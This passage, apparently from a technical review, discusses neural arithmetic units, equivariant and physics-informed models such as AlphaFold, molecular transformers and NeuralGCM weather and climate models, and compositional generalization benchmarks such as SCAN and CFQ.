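Training adjusts Ŵ, M̂ and G. Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and ε is a tiny number that prevents the logarithm of zero. The formula for W draws each weight towards −1, 0 or 1. With weights at those values, the adding part, a, can only add, subtract or ignore each input.

The multiplying part, m, takes a weighted sum of the inputs' logarithms and exponentiates the result. With weights of 1 and 1 and inputs of 3 and 5, it computes exp(ln 3 + ln 5) = exp(1.099 + 1.609) = exp(2.708) = 15. With weights of 1 and −1, it computes exp(ln 3 − ln 5) = 3/5 = 0.6. If training finds these exact weights, the layer works on numbers of any size. The gate g chooses between the two parts.

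The layer mishandles negative numbers. A logarithm needs a positive input, so the multiplying part uses |x|, which loses the sign and gives 15 for −3 times 5. The gate also fails when the sign of every input is reversed. Since σ(−s) = 1 − σ(s), a gate of 0.01 becomes 0.99, so a layer that has learned to multiply 3 and 5 would add −3 and −5 and output about −8 instead of 15.

Training is also unreliable. If the gate is halfway, the layer outputs the average of the sum and the product, 11.5 for inputs of 3 and 5, and gradients reach both parts at once. A weight of −1 makes the layer divide by the input, so an input near zero produces a huge output and a huge gradient. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the output is about ten million.

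*Neural Arithmetic Units* (Madsen and Johansen, 2020) measured how often training succeeds. The models received 100 numbers and had to add up two groups of them and combine the totals with one operation. They were trained on numbers between 1 and 2 and tested on numbers between 2 and 6. The table gives the percentage of 100 training runs that found a solution accurate on the test range.

| Operation | Full unit with gate | Matching part alone, no gate | Madsen and Johansen's units |
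|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Subtraction | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Multiplication | 0 | 31 | 98 |

The adding part alone always succeeded, so the gate caused the failures in addition and subtraction. In multiplication, even the correct part alone failed in most runs. Madsen and Johansen replaced the logarithms with the product of (wᵢxᵢ + 1 − wᵢ) over all inputs, where each weight wᵢ is between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 includes the input, and a weight of 0 replaces it with 1. With weights of 1, the inputs −3 and 5 correctly give −15. The new unit can't divide, so it avoids the huge values that division produced near zero. The designer also has to choose between the adding and multiplying units, the choice the gate had failed to learn.

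### Calculators inside language models

A language model receives numbers as text and also has to work out which operation the text calls for. Two recent designs use ordinary exact computation for the arithmetic and train only the parts that choose the numbers and the operation.

*OccamLLM* (2024) connects a language model to a small symbolic network whose units are operations such as addition, multiplication, logarithms and square roots. At each step, a trained component uses the language model's internal activity to select an operation and the numbers in the text to apply it to. A trained switch then determines whether the next output comes from the symbolic network or the language model, whose weights stay fixed. With Llama 3 8B, the system got 100% of single operations right and did better than the much larger GPT-4o, even when GPT-4o could run its own code. It also did better on average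 across a range of mathematical word problems.

*IGC* (2025) builds a calculator into the layers of a Llama model. The module extracts the numbers and the operation, calculates the result on the GPU and feeds it back into the network's activations. A gate keeps the module from affecting text that involves no arithmetic. On a standard arithmetic benchmark with numbers of up to five digits, the fine-tuned model scored 98% to 99% on every kind of task, including multiplication. Language models without tools had done much worse on multiplication, even those almost a hundred times larger.

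A model that calls an external calculator has to write out the expression, wait for the result and read it back as text. A built-in calculator needs no extra text and gives its result in a single pass, but it has only the operations its designer included, whereas a code interpreter can run any program the model writes. With either, the model can still choose the wrong operation or copy a number incorrectly. *OccamLLM* showed its advantage over the code interpreter in a comparison with a 2024 model, and more recent models may use external tools more reliably.

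## Symmetry and physical law in scientific models

Many scientific models also combine designed and learned computation, though few of their designers call them neurosymbolic. Their built-in knowledge is unusually reliable. A molecule has the same energy however it is rotated, and the motion of air follows equations that physicists have tested for well over a century. Using such facts correctly avoids the error floor that a wrong symmetry causes. These fields now have very large datasets, so they offer the strongest test of whether built-in knowledge still helps when data are plentiful.

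### What an equivariant layer computes

The simplest layer multiplies an arrow v in three-dimensional space by a 3×3 table of weights W. Equivariance to rotation requires W(Rv) = R(Wv) for every arrow v and every rotation R. If v points straight up, rotating it about the vertical axis doesn't change it, so the rotation can't change Wv either. Only vertical arrows are unchanged by all such rotations, so W can stretch, shrink or flip v but not tilt it. The same argument applies to every direction. Any direction can be rotated into any other, so the scaling factor must be the same for all of them, which leaves one free weight instead of nine.

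A layer with a single weight can't learn much, so practical designs learn from quantities that rotation leaves alone, such as distances and angles. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, draw on a theorem about functions that take several arrows and return one. If such a function is equivariant to rotations and mirror images, it has the form

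h(v₁, …, vₙ) = Σₜ fₜ(v₁, …, vₙ) vₜ,

where each fₜ is a number that rotations and mirror images don't change. An ordinary network can compute these numbers from the arrows' lengths and the angles between them, and the arrows supply the directions.

Suppose an atom has one neighbour at (1, 0, 0) and another at (0, 2, 0), and the network turns the distances 1 and 2 into the numbers 0.5 and −0.1. The predicted force on the atom is 0.5 × (1, 0, 0) − 0.1 × (0, 2, 0) = (0.5, −0.2, 0). A quarter-turn about the third axis moves the neighbours to (0, 1, 0) and (−2, 0, 0). The distances don't change, so the network gives the same two numbers, and the force becomes (0.2, 0.5, 0). This is the old force rotated by the same quarter-turn, and the layer has this property even before training.

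The formula also limits what such a layer can do, because its output is always a combination of the input arrows. If all the atoms lie in a plane, the predicted forces lie in that plane, which is correct for forces between atoms. But if the input describes only the shape of a box in mid-air, no setting of the weights can make the layer predict that the box will fall, because no input arrow indicates which way is down. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024), which models falling and colliding objects, therefore treats the direction of gravity as an input that rotates with the scene.

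Adding up arrows can also lose information. For neighbours at the same distance from the central atom, the arrows to four at the corners of a square add up to zero, and so do the arrows to four at the corners of a tetrahedron. Many designs therefore use richer features that describe how the neighbours are spread over all directions, with a level of detail set by the maximum rotation order, L. *Universal and efficient graph neural networks with dynamic attention* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation grows as L⁶ in the original designs and as L³ in a newer one, so doubling L multiplies it by 64 or by 8. Finer features also need more data. On a collection of small organic molecules, the paper's network had a lower error with L = 2 than with L = 3 at most training set sizes. On a larger collection of crystals, higher orders did better with plenty of data but overfitted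 with little.

### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts this shape from the protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins. In a blind competition in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

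The last part of AlphaFold 2, the structure module, has rotation and translation symmetry built in. It treats every residue as a rigid triangle of three backbone atoms with its own position and orientation. If residue A is at the origin facing along the x-axis and residue B is at (3, 4), then B is 3 units ahead of A and 4 to its left. A quarter-turn of the whole protein moves B to (−4, 3) and leaves A facing along the y-axis, so B is still 3 ahead and 4 to the left. The module computes only with relations of this kind. It places a few points in each residue's own frame of reference, and the influence of one residue on another depends partly on the distance between their points. The module then moves and turns each triangle by an amount it predicts in that triangle's own frame. Rotating or shifting the whole protein therefore rotates or shifts every intermediate structure and the final one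 in the same way.

AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA, drug-like molecules and ions. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. This model works directly on atom coordinates and has no built-in symmetry to rotations or shifts.

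AlphaFold 3 replaced AlphaFold 2's structure module, which had symmetry built in, with a diffusion model that did not, for three reasons. Removing most of the structure module's complexity had lowered AlphaFold 2's accuracy only modestly. The module's frames and angles were designed for amino acids and were awkward to extend to arbitrary molecules. AlphaFold 2 had also needed carefully tuned penalties against chemically impossible structures, which the diffusion model could do without. In place of the built-in symmetry, AlphaFold 3 used data augmentation, training the diffusion model on 48 randomly rotated, shifted and noised copies of every structure.

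On a benchmark of 428 proteins with a small molecule attached, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position in about 76% of cases. Vina, a standard docking program, did so in about 52%, even though it received the protein's true structure. AlphaFold 3 was also more accurate than its predecessor on proteins alone. These results show that a leading model can do without built-in symmetry, but they don't show how much the symmetry helped, because so much else changed between the two versions.

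The simpler design did give up a guarantee of correct handedness. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and AlphaFold 3 produced the wrong form in 4.4% of the benchmark's cases. No rotation turns a left-handed molecule into a right-handed one, so rotation symmetry alone would not have prevented these errors. AlphaFold 2 avoided them in proteins because its ready-made residues already had the right handedness.

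### The same task with and without symmetry

Brehmer and colleagues isolated the effect of symmetry by comparing a standard transformer with one that was equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections but otherwise as similar as possible. The models predicted the positions of three to ten colliding objects at the next moment from their positions at two earlier moments. Both models had other knowledge built in, since they ignored the order of their inputs and moved each object as a rigid body.

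With few training examples and a fixed amount of computation, the equivariant model did much better than the standard one. Training the standard model on randomly transformed copies of the examples (data augmentation) closed the gap, but only when training passed over the same examples thousands of times.

It did not replace the computation. Brehmer and colleagues varied the training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, with practically unlimited data, and fitted a curve for the lowest loss each model could reach with C operations:

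standard: 1.03 / C^0.268
equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236.

At every budget Brehmer and colleagues tested, the equivariant model's loss was about half the standard model's. By these formulas, the standard model would need about 12 times as many operations to match the loss the equivariant model reaches with 10¹⁸. An advantage of this size can't be relied on in practice, because they counted theoretical operations, and two of their models with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time. The equivariant transformer ran less efficiently on current hardware than standard transformers do.

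It is also unclear how far the advantage extends. The fitted exponents slightly favour the standard model, and if the curves continued unchanged, they would cross at about 10²⁷ operations. But the exponents are uncertain enough that they may be equal, in which case the curves would never cross. The largest language models of 2024 used about 10²⁵ operations, a million times more than the largest budget in the experiment.

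### A plain transformer learns about distance

Predicting energies and forces in molecules is a harder test, because the data are large and varied and the built-in designs are mature. Chemists compute these quantities with density functional theory, an accurate but slow approximation to quantum mechanics, and train networks to imitate it. Most of these networks are graph networks, which connect each atom to its neighbours within a cutoff distance that the designer picks. Many are also equivariant.

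Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, removed all of these built-in physical assumptions. Their transformer receives each atom's type and coordinates, along with the molecule's charge and spin, and any atom can influence any other. They trained it on 4 million structures from Open Molecules 2025, a public collection ranging from protein fragments to battery electrolytes. They then measured attention, the weight the model gives one atom when updating another.

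In the transformer's early layers, attention fell off roughly as 1/r² with the distance r, as the electrostatic force does, and in later layers roughly as 1/r, as electrostatic energy does. The early decline happened at around 6 to 12 ångströms, the range from which designers of graph networks usually pick their cutoff. Unlike a fixed cutoff, the distance that contained 90% of an atom's attention varied in some layers, from about 2 ångströms for tightly packed atoms to 15 for isolated ones.

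A short calculation shows how a general network can produce such a pattern. Attention weights are proportional to e^score, where the score multiplies features of one atom by features of the other. If these features include an atom's coordinates x and their squared length, the score can equal

−σ(‖xᵢ‖² + ‖xⱼ‖² − 2xᵢ·xⱼ) = −σ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖².

The weight is then e^(−σr²), a bell curve in the distance r. Adding bell curves of many widths can give a power law, since the integral of e^(−r²t) over all t from 0 to infinity is 1/r². The architecture can therefore easily form a distance rule, although none is built in.

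Kreiman and colleagues confirmed that the data determine the rule. They replaced the energies with invented ones that followed 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴ and trained new transformers on them. The exponent in the attention weights rose with the true exponent. It was far from the true value in small models trained on little data, but came closer as model size and the amount of data increased.

The billion-parameter version of the transformer had a mean energy error of 118 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), compared with 130 for eSEN, an equivariant graph network with 6 million parameters that trained on the same data with about the same amount of computation. The transformer was also faster, taking 17 milliseconds for a system of 100 atoms against eSEN's 26. Its force error was clearly worse, at 18.4 meV per ångström against 13.0. Forces matter most for simulating how molecules move, but in short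 simulations of ten molecules, the transformer reproduced the distances between atoms better than two versions of eSEN did, with a larger model as the reference.

The title's "without physical priors" is also a little too strong. Kreiman and colleagues trained on rotated copies of the molecules, which supplied the symmetry through the data. The resulting model was not exactly equivariant, but the forces it predicted for a rotated molecule pointed in almost exactly the right direction.

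Conservation of energy did need a hard constraint. Real forces are the slopes of an energy surface, so an isolated molecule's total energy stays constant as it moves. A network that predicts forces separately from energy can violate this law, and total energy drifted in simulations with the first version of the transformer. Kreiman and colleagues then retrained it to compute forces as the slope of its predicted energy. This kept total energy constant in simulations of five molecules, but training became less stable.

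### Symmetry as a training penalty

Between built-in symmetry and rotated copies there is a third choice, a soft constraint. TransIP, which Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials Without Explicit Equivariance*, is a transformer with an added penalty. The transformer turns a molecule m into a list of numbers f(m). A small second network T receives f(m) and a rotation g, and has to predict the list for the rotated molecule. The penalty is

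‖f(g·m) − T(g, f(m))‖².

It is zero only if the effect of rotating the molecule can be calculated from f(m) and the rotation alone. Elhag and colleagues handle shifts separately, by subtracting the molecule's average position from every atom's coordinates. This makes the model exactly invariant to shifts, so it only has to learn rotations.

After five passes through one million molecules, TransIP's force error was 255 meV per ångström with the penalty, compared with 600 for the same transformer trained on rotated copies. On four million molecules, the error with the penalty fell from 147 for the smallest model to 58 for the largest, while the error with rotated copies rose from 180 to 485. Augmentation can still work in large models, since the billion-parameter transformer of Kreiman and colleagues also learned from rotated copies and reached 18.4 after much longer training. The penalty appears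 to help most when training is short.

The table compares longer-trained models on the same test molecules, which have chemical compositions that do not occur in the training data.

| Model | Treatment of rotation | Force error (meV per ångström) |
|---|---|---|
| eSEN, small | Built in | 13.0 |
| eSEN, small, forces as slopes of the energy | Built in | 11.1 |
| GemNet-OC | Built in | 9.0 |
| eSEN, medium | Built in | 6.8 |
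| Plain transformer, 1 billion parameters | Rotated copies | 18.4 |
| TransIP, 302 million parameters | Penalty | 14.7 |

On this dataset, at the sizes people have tried, models with exact built-in symmetry still predict forces best, and the medium eSEN has less than half the force error of either transformer. On energy per atom, the largest TransIP model beat the small eSEN (1.60 meV against 2.19) but not the medium one (1.32). The TransIP model processed about 25,000 atoms per second, against 15,000 for eSEN. These longer TransIP runs also received the distances between atoms as extra features, which don't change under rotation, so they had some built-in geometry. The models in the table did not all use the same amount of computation, so the comparison doesn't show which approach would win with unlimited resources.

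### How a transformer comes to respect a symmetry

Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested which symmetries a transformer learns easily from transformed copies of its training examples. They trained small transformers, with two blocks and one attention head per block, to classify objects represented as clouds of points. The transformers learned shifts, rotations and changes of scale from few copies, but needed more for combinations, such as a rotation together with a shift. Transformations that distort angles, such as stretching an object in one direction, remained difficult even with many copies.

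For the simple symmetries, the transformers also handled transformations larger than any in training. Deep Sets, which processes each point separately and adds up the results, did little better than guessing on larger shifts. Both architectures ignore the order of the points, but attention also compares points with each other, which the other symmetries require.

The trained networks used a different mechanism for each symmetry. For rotations, the attention pattern hardly changed when the object turned. The score between two points is a weighted product of their coordinates, and if the weights are a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is a multiple of the points' dot product, which rotation doesn't change. For shifts, attention often concentrated on a single landmark point, and the network subtracted information about it from every other point. For example, points at 3, 5 and 9 on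 a line become 0, 2 and 6 when measured from the first point, and shifting them to 103, 105 and 109 gives the same result. For scale, the network relied on a standard layer that divides each point's features by their spread.

The learned symmetry was only approximate. In an exactly equivariant attention layer, the matrix that computes the values attention adds up must be a multiple of the identity, the one-weight matrix described earlier. The trained matrices did not have this form. They acted almost like multiples of the identity on the shapes in the data, but nothing guarantees that they would on other shapes.

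These experiments may help explain why AlphaFold 3 and similar models do well without built-in symmetry, since molecules have exactly the symmetries that transformers learn most easily. Santos-Escriche and colleagues draw the same connection, but they tested tiny networks on simple data, and they warn against treating data augmentation as a general substitute for building symmetry into the architecture. Designers have more reason to build in a symmetry that transformers learn less easily.

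### Equations for the wind, a network for the clouds

Weather models can build in physical equations as well as symmetries. A general circulation model, the traditional tool for forecasting, divides the atmosphere into cells and solves the equations of air motion. Clouds, sunlight and turbulence act on scales smaller than a cell, so modellers approximate them with hand-tuned formulas. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) kept the equations and replaced the hand-tuned formulas with a neural network.

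Their model, NeuralGCM, follows seven quantities, including temperature, surface pressure and three forms of water. Leaving out numerical details, each step computes

new state = old state + Δt × [equations(whole atmosphere) + network(one column)].

The equations move air, heat and moisture around the globe. The network takes in one vertical column of the atmosphere, with the sunlight, sea ice and sea surface temperature there, and outputs how fast unresolved processes change each quantity in that column. It applies the same weights to every column on Earth. Because the network changes only the column it takes in, only the equations can move water from one region to another. Researchers can therefore see how much water each column gains or loses locally, whereas a fully learned model combines that amount with transport.

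Earlier hybrid models trained the network separately and then inserted it into the equations, which often made the combined model unstable. Kochkov and colleagues instead wrote the equation solver so that gradients can pass through it. Training runs the whole model forward, compares the result with past weather and sends the error back through hundreds of steps, so the network learns to work with the equations and their errors. They began with six-hour forecasts, because the untrained model was too inaccurate for longer ones, and then lengthened them to up to five days.

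For the first one to three days, NeuralGCM and GraphCast, a fully learned model from Google DeepMind, had the lowest errors among the systems tested. A version of NeuralGCM that produces many possible forecasts beat the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the leading physics-based system, on almost all measures. Its forecasts were less blurry than those of the fully learned models and kept a better balance between wind and pressure, though the physics-based model was more realistic in both respects. Kochkov and colleagues also trained NeuralGCM and GraphCast on data up to 2017 and tested them on the next five years. GraphCast's errors tended to grow with distance from the training years, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend.

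Fully learned models have since produced good ensembles too. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two of them with the ECMWF ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a 25% lower error than the ECMWF ensemble on a standard score for probability forecasts, and WeatherGen, a diffusion model, had a 17% lower one. A model therefore no longer has to be a hybrid like NeuralGCM to beat the physics-based ensemble, and accuracy on ordinary forecasts has become a weak argument for keeping the equations.

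### Record-breaking weather

Physical law should matter most when the weather goes beyond anything in the training data. The equations of motion still hold at record-breaking temperatures, for which a learned model has no training examples.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this on events that broke local monthly records set from 1979 to 2017, including about 163,000 heat records in 2020. Across all locations and times, GraphCast and Fuxi, both fully learned models, forecast temperature better than ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. On the record-breaking events alone, the physics-based model was better for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their predictions had a soft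 ceiling. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation. In its press release on the study, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) listed hybrid modelling among the remedies.

However, the learned models in that test each gave a single forecast and were trained to minimize squared error, which makes them predict the average outcome. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees and the record is 41. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is 40, below the record, even though the record has a 50% chance of being broken. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible outcome, so it will sometimes reach 42. Choosing the test cases because they turned out to be records makes the average forecast look even worse. Zhang and colleagues got the same ranking when they selected cases by the forecast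 instead, but their check still compared an average with a single outcome.

Wessel and colleagues avoided the mismatch by comparing ensembles with ensembles. The table shows their results for record heat. The first column of figures gives the share of records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, over lead times of up to five days. The second gives the improvement over the physics-based ensemble in predicting, three days ahead, whether a record would be broken.

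| System | Records above every forecast (%) | Improvement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based ensemble | 39–45 | – |
| The same with a statistical correction | 9–16 | 14 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21 | 21 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17 | 24 |

The raw physics-based ensemble missed so many records partly because its forecasts were too similar to one another. A statistical correction fixed most of that, but the learned models still predicted records better.

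WeatherNext 2's 2022 forecasts came from a model trained on data through 2021, while Wessel and colleagues defined records by the years up to 2017, so the training data may already have included values as extreme as some of their records. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) instead used records from 1979 to 2021 and tested forecasts at increasing margins above them, in steps scaled to local variability. Four fully learned ensembles beat the physics-based one on heat and cold at almost every lead time and margin. For heat, their advantage grew with the margin, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted extreme records too often. For wind, their advantage shrank at larger margins and longer lead times.

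Learned models may be able to forecast record local weather because local records are seldom global records. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, reports evidence that these models can forecast unprecedented weather in one region from similar events in others. For example, Madrid has had temperatures that London never has. If so, success on local records is little evidence that the models can forecast conditions that no place on Earth has yet had.

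### Warmer climates

That harder case applies to climate models, which also have to run for decades, so small errors can build up. Kochkov and colleagues ran NeuralGCM for 40 simulated years from 37 starting points, supplying the historical sea temperatures and sea ice. Fifteen runs became unstable. The other 22 followed the observed rise in global temperature, with smaller regional errors than 22 conventional climate models given the same kind of sea data. In a separate one-year test, NeuralGCM produced 83 tropical cyclones, close to the 86 in that year's weather record, while a much more detailed physics-based model produced 40. NeuralGCM can simulate 70,000 days in 24 hours on a single AI chip, while the detailed model simulates 19 days in the same time on almost 14,000 processor cores.

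Kochkov and colleagues then raised the sea temperatures above historical levels. With 1 or 2 degrees of warming, NeuralGCM reproduced some of the changes that climate scientists expect. With 4 degrees, its response differed from those expectations, and the warmer simulations drifted over time. The equations of air motion still hold in a warmer world, but much of the response to warming depends on clouds and radiation, which NeuralGCM learns from past weather.

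*AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026) notes that the model's public version also has no input for carbon dioxide. The gas can affect the model's output only through the sea temperatures that a user supplies, so training cannot teach the model the direct effect of carbon dioxide on the air.

Adding carbon dioxide as an input brings a different risk. Its concentration rose steadily throughout the training period, so a network can use it to infer the date. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) reports that versions of ACE2, a fully learned climate model, appear to rely on this steady rise more than on sea temperature. A recent comparison project therefore withheld carbon dioxide from all its models and required them to reproduce the warming trend from the sea data alone. A modified ACE2 did not learn the trend properly.

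NeuralGCM's 22 stable runs did follow the trend from sea data, which favours the hybrid design, though they were not part of the same comparison. NeuralGCM also had a small advantage in a November 2026 test, where unusual summer conditions over land lasted for a more realistic time than in a version of ACE2, which lost them too soon. To address the larger gaps, Kochkov and colleagues suggest building in more physics, such as replacing the learned model of radiation with a physical one.

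## Grammar-like structure against general learning in language

Nobody has written down all the rules of a language the way physicists have written down the equations of air motion. Some rules are clear. For example, *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) points out that anyone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice" and "sing and dax". Other parts of language, such as the many ways people phrase the same request, don't follow tidy rules. A designer who builds the clear rules into a network has to avoid making the rest harder to learn.

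### SCAN

Lake and Baroni created SCAN, an artificial language of 13 words, to test whether networks learn such rules on their own. Each of its 20,910 commands translates into exactly one sequence of actions.

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |

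Recurrent networks were trained to take in a command word by word and then produce the actions one by one. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the others right. With training on only 4% of the commands, accuracy was still about 93%.

The networks failed when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. In one split of the data, the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right, and only 60.2% when the researchers supplied the correct length of each answer. In another split, training included the single command "jump" and all the commands without that word. The best network got 1.2% right on test commands such as "jump twice", which it had to work out from "jump", "walk" and "walk twice".

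The same test with "turn left" as the new command gave 90.3%, probably because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP occurs in only one. The network's representation of "run" was similar to those of "look" and "walk", but its representation of "jump" was unlike any other. When training also included 8 commands that combined "jump" with other words, accuracy rose to 38.3%, and with 32 such commands it rose to 88.4%. The networks could therefore represent the right function, but their inductive bias did not lead them to it when "jump" appeared only by itself in training.

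### A stack machine with a neural operator

In *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020) solved SCAN with a model called NeSS. Its neural network operates a small symbolic machine that builds the answer from pieces, instead of writing the answer directly.

The machine keeps its work in a stack of frames and works on the top one. SHIFT moves the next word of the command into the top frame, and REDUCE replaces the frame's contents with output symbols. PUSH opens a new frame, and POP closes it and adds its contents to the frame below. CONCAT_S joins chosen items from the frame, which it numbers from 0. CONCAT_M does the same but puts the result in a separate memory, and FINAL returns the answer. The command "run and jump twice" could take these steps:

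| Step | Operation | Top frame | Frame below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SHIFT | run | |
| 2 | REDUCE to RUN | RUN | |
| 3 | SHIFT | RUN, and | |
| 4 | PUSH | empty | RUN, and |
| 5 | SHIFT | jump | RUN, and |
| 6 | REDUCE to JUMP | JUMP | RUN, and |
| 7 | SHIFT | JUMP, twice | RUN, and |
| 8 | CONCAT_S 0, 0 | JUMP JUMP | RUN, and |
| 9 | POP | RUN, and, JUMP JUMP | |
| 10 | CONCAT_S 0, 2 | RUN JUMP JUMP | |
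| 11 | FINAL | RUN JUMP JUMP | |

At each step the network receives only the next word, the top two frames and the memory, so it can handle "jump twice" in much the same way in short and long commands.

NeSS assumes that its machine can build the answer to a command by copying, repeating and reordering the answers to its phrases. It also assumes that words fall into categories. If two commands lead to the same sequence of operations, training puts the words in matching positions into the same category, so "twice" ends up with "thrice". The training data must include short examples that teach the pieces of longer ones, because training goes through the commands in order of length.

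The training examples don't specify which operations NeSS should use, so training searches for a sequence of steps that produces the correct answer. The network could turn the whole command into the whole answer with a single REDUCE. To prevent this, the search limits REDUCE to two output symbols on SCAN and accepts the one-step solution only when it finds nothing else. That solution remains available after training, so NeSS can represent everything an ordinary sequence model can, and its structure mainly affects which solution training finds.

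NeSS scored 100% in all five runs on the "jump" split, the length split, and a third split that leaves out the phrase "around right". Without the categories, it scored 100% in two runs but only about 20% in the other three. Those three runs failed on commands such as "jump around right thrice", which needs 24 actions. That is too long for the training data, which contain "around right twice" but never "around right thrice". A network that has not learned to treat "thrice" like "twice" may apply it to "right" first, which gives 16 actions.

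The exactness of the machine also matters, since an earlier recurrent network with a soft, differentiable stack scored 17.0% on the length split and 0.0% on the "jump" split. NeSS learned to parse a small programming language from 100 to 150 examples with an average length of about 10, then parsed inputs of length 5,000 without error. However, Chen and colleagues tested it only on artificial languages and a narrow set of translated sentences, and left more natural language to future work.

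### New combinations of familiar pieces

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. Each action in an answer depends little on the actions before it, which favours simple models. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, built a harder test called CFQ. It has 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, and the model must translate each one into a database query. A program generated the questions from 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN.

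Because a program wrote the questions, Keysers and colleagues know which rules each one uses and how they combine. They call the individual rules atoms and the combinations compounds. Suppose training includes "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?". The question "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" then has familiar atoms in new compounds. To measure how new the compounds are, they use

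compound divergence = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 qₖ^0.9,

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of compound k in the training and test data. If the shares match, the sum is 1 and the divergence is 0. If the two sets have no compounds in common, the divergence is 1. The small exponent on pₖ means that it matters much more whether a compound occurs in training than how often. A compound that is a hundred times rarer in training than in the test still contributes 0.01^0.1, or 63%, of what it would with equal shares.

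Maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits make compound divergence as large as possible while keeping the atoms about equally common in the training and test sets. On CFQ, three general networks scored between 97% and 99% on a random split but only 15% to 19% on the MCD splits, even with about 96,000 training questions. Compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in length explained at most 22%.

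### Specialized designs away from home

Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, tested whether designs that had worked on SCAN also helped on CFQ. They compared these designs with T5, a transformer that Google had pretrained on ordinary English text and that they trained further on each task. T5 comes in several sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

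| Model | SCAN, "jump" | SCAN, length | SCAN, MCD | CFQ, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with attention | 0.0 | 14.1 | 6.1 | 14.9 |
| Transformer | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 17.8 |
| CGPS (designed for SCAN) | 98.8 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| T5 small, no pretraining | 1.4 | 19.4 | 0.9 | 21.4 |
| T5 small | 84.1 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 28.0 |
| T5 base | 99.5 | 14.4 | 15.4 | 31.2 |
| T5 with 11 billion parameters | 98.3 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 40.9 |

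CGPS builds in a separation between the meaning of a word and the structure of the command. It processes every word once without context, to determine which action to produce, and once with context, to determine where in the answer the action goes. This works well when the test only replaces "walk" with "jump". On CFQ, CGPS did worse than every general network in the comparison except one designed for learning algorithms. It requires every output symbol to come from a word in the input, but database queries contain symbols that correspond to no word in the question. Furrer and colleagues added dummy words to the questions to supply these symbols, but the model still did poorly.

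Pretrained models matched the specialized design on the "jump" split without knowledge of SCAN. Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly teaches a model which words are alike, so that it can replace one with another. This does not teach the model to build longer answers, and pretraining lowered accuracy on the length split by 8.5 points on average. Larger models did better on CFQ but not on longer SCAN commands.

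LANE, a SCAN design that learns to break a command into expressions with variables, scored 100% on SCAN's MCD splits, better than CGPS. But Furrer and colleagues expected it to need substantial changes for CFQ, so its perfect score was little evidence of how it would do on other tasks. *-CFQ* (2020), a follow-up, notes that the accuracy of specialized architectures also falls as compound divergence rises.

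### A learned grammar with a general model behind it

CFQ's questions still come from a program. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) added questions written by people, taken from GeoQuery, a small set of questions about US geography, and Spider, a larger set covering many databases. Success on SCAN did not predict success on these questions. CGPS, a model designed for SCAN, scored 62.1% on GeoQuery's standard split, against 92.9% for the base version of T5. Another model designed for SCAN, which had scored 91.0% on "jump", got every question wrong on a GeoQuery split with new compounds.

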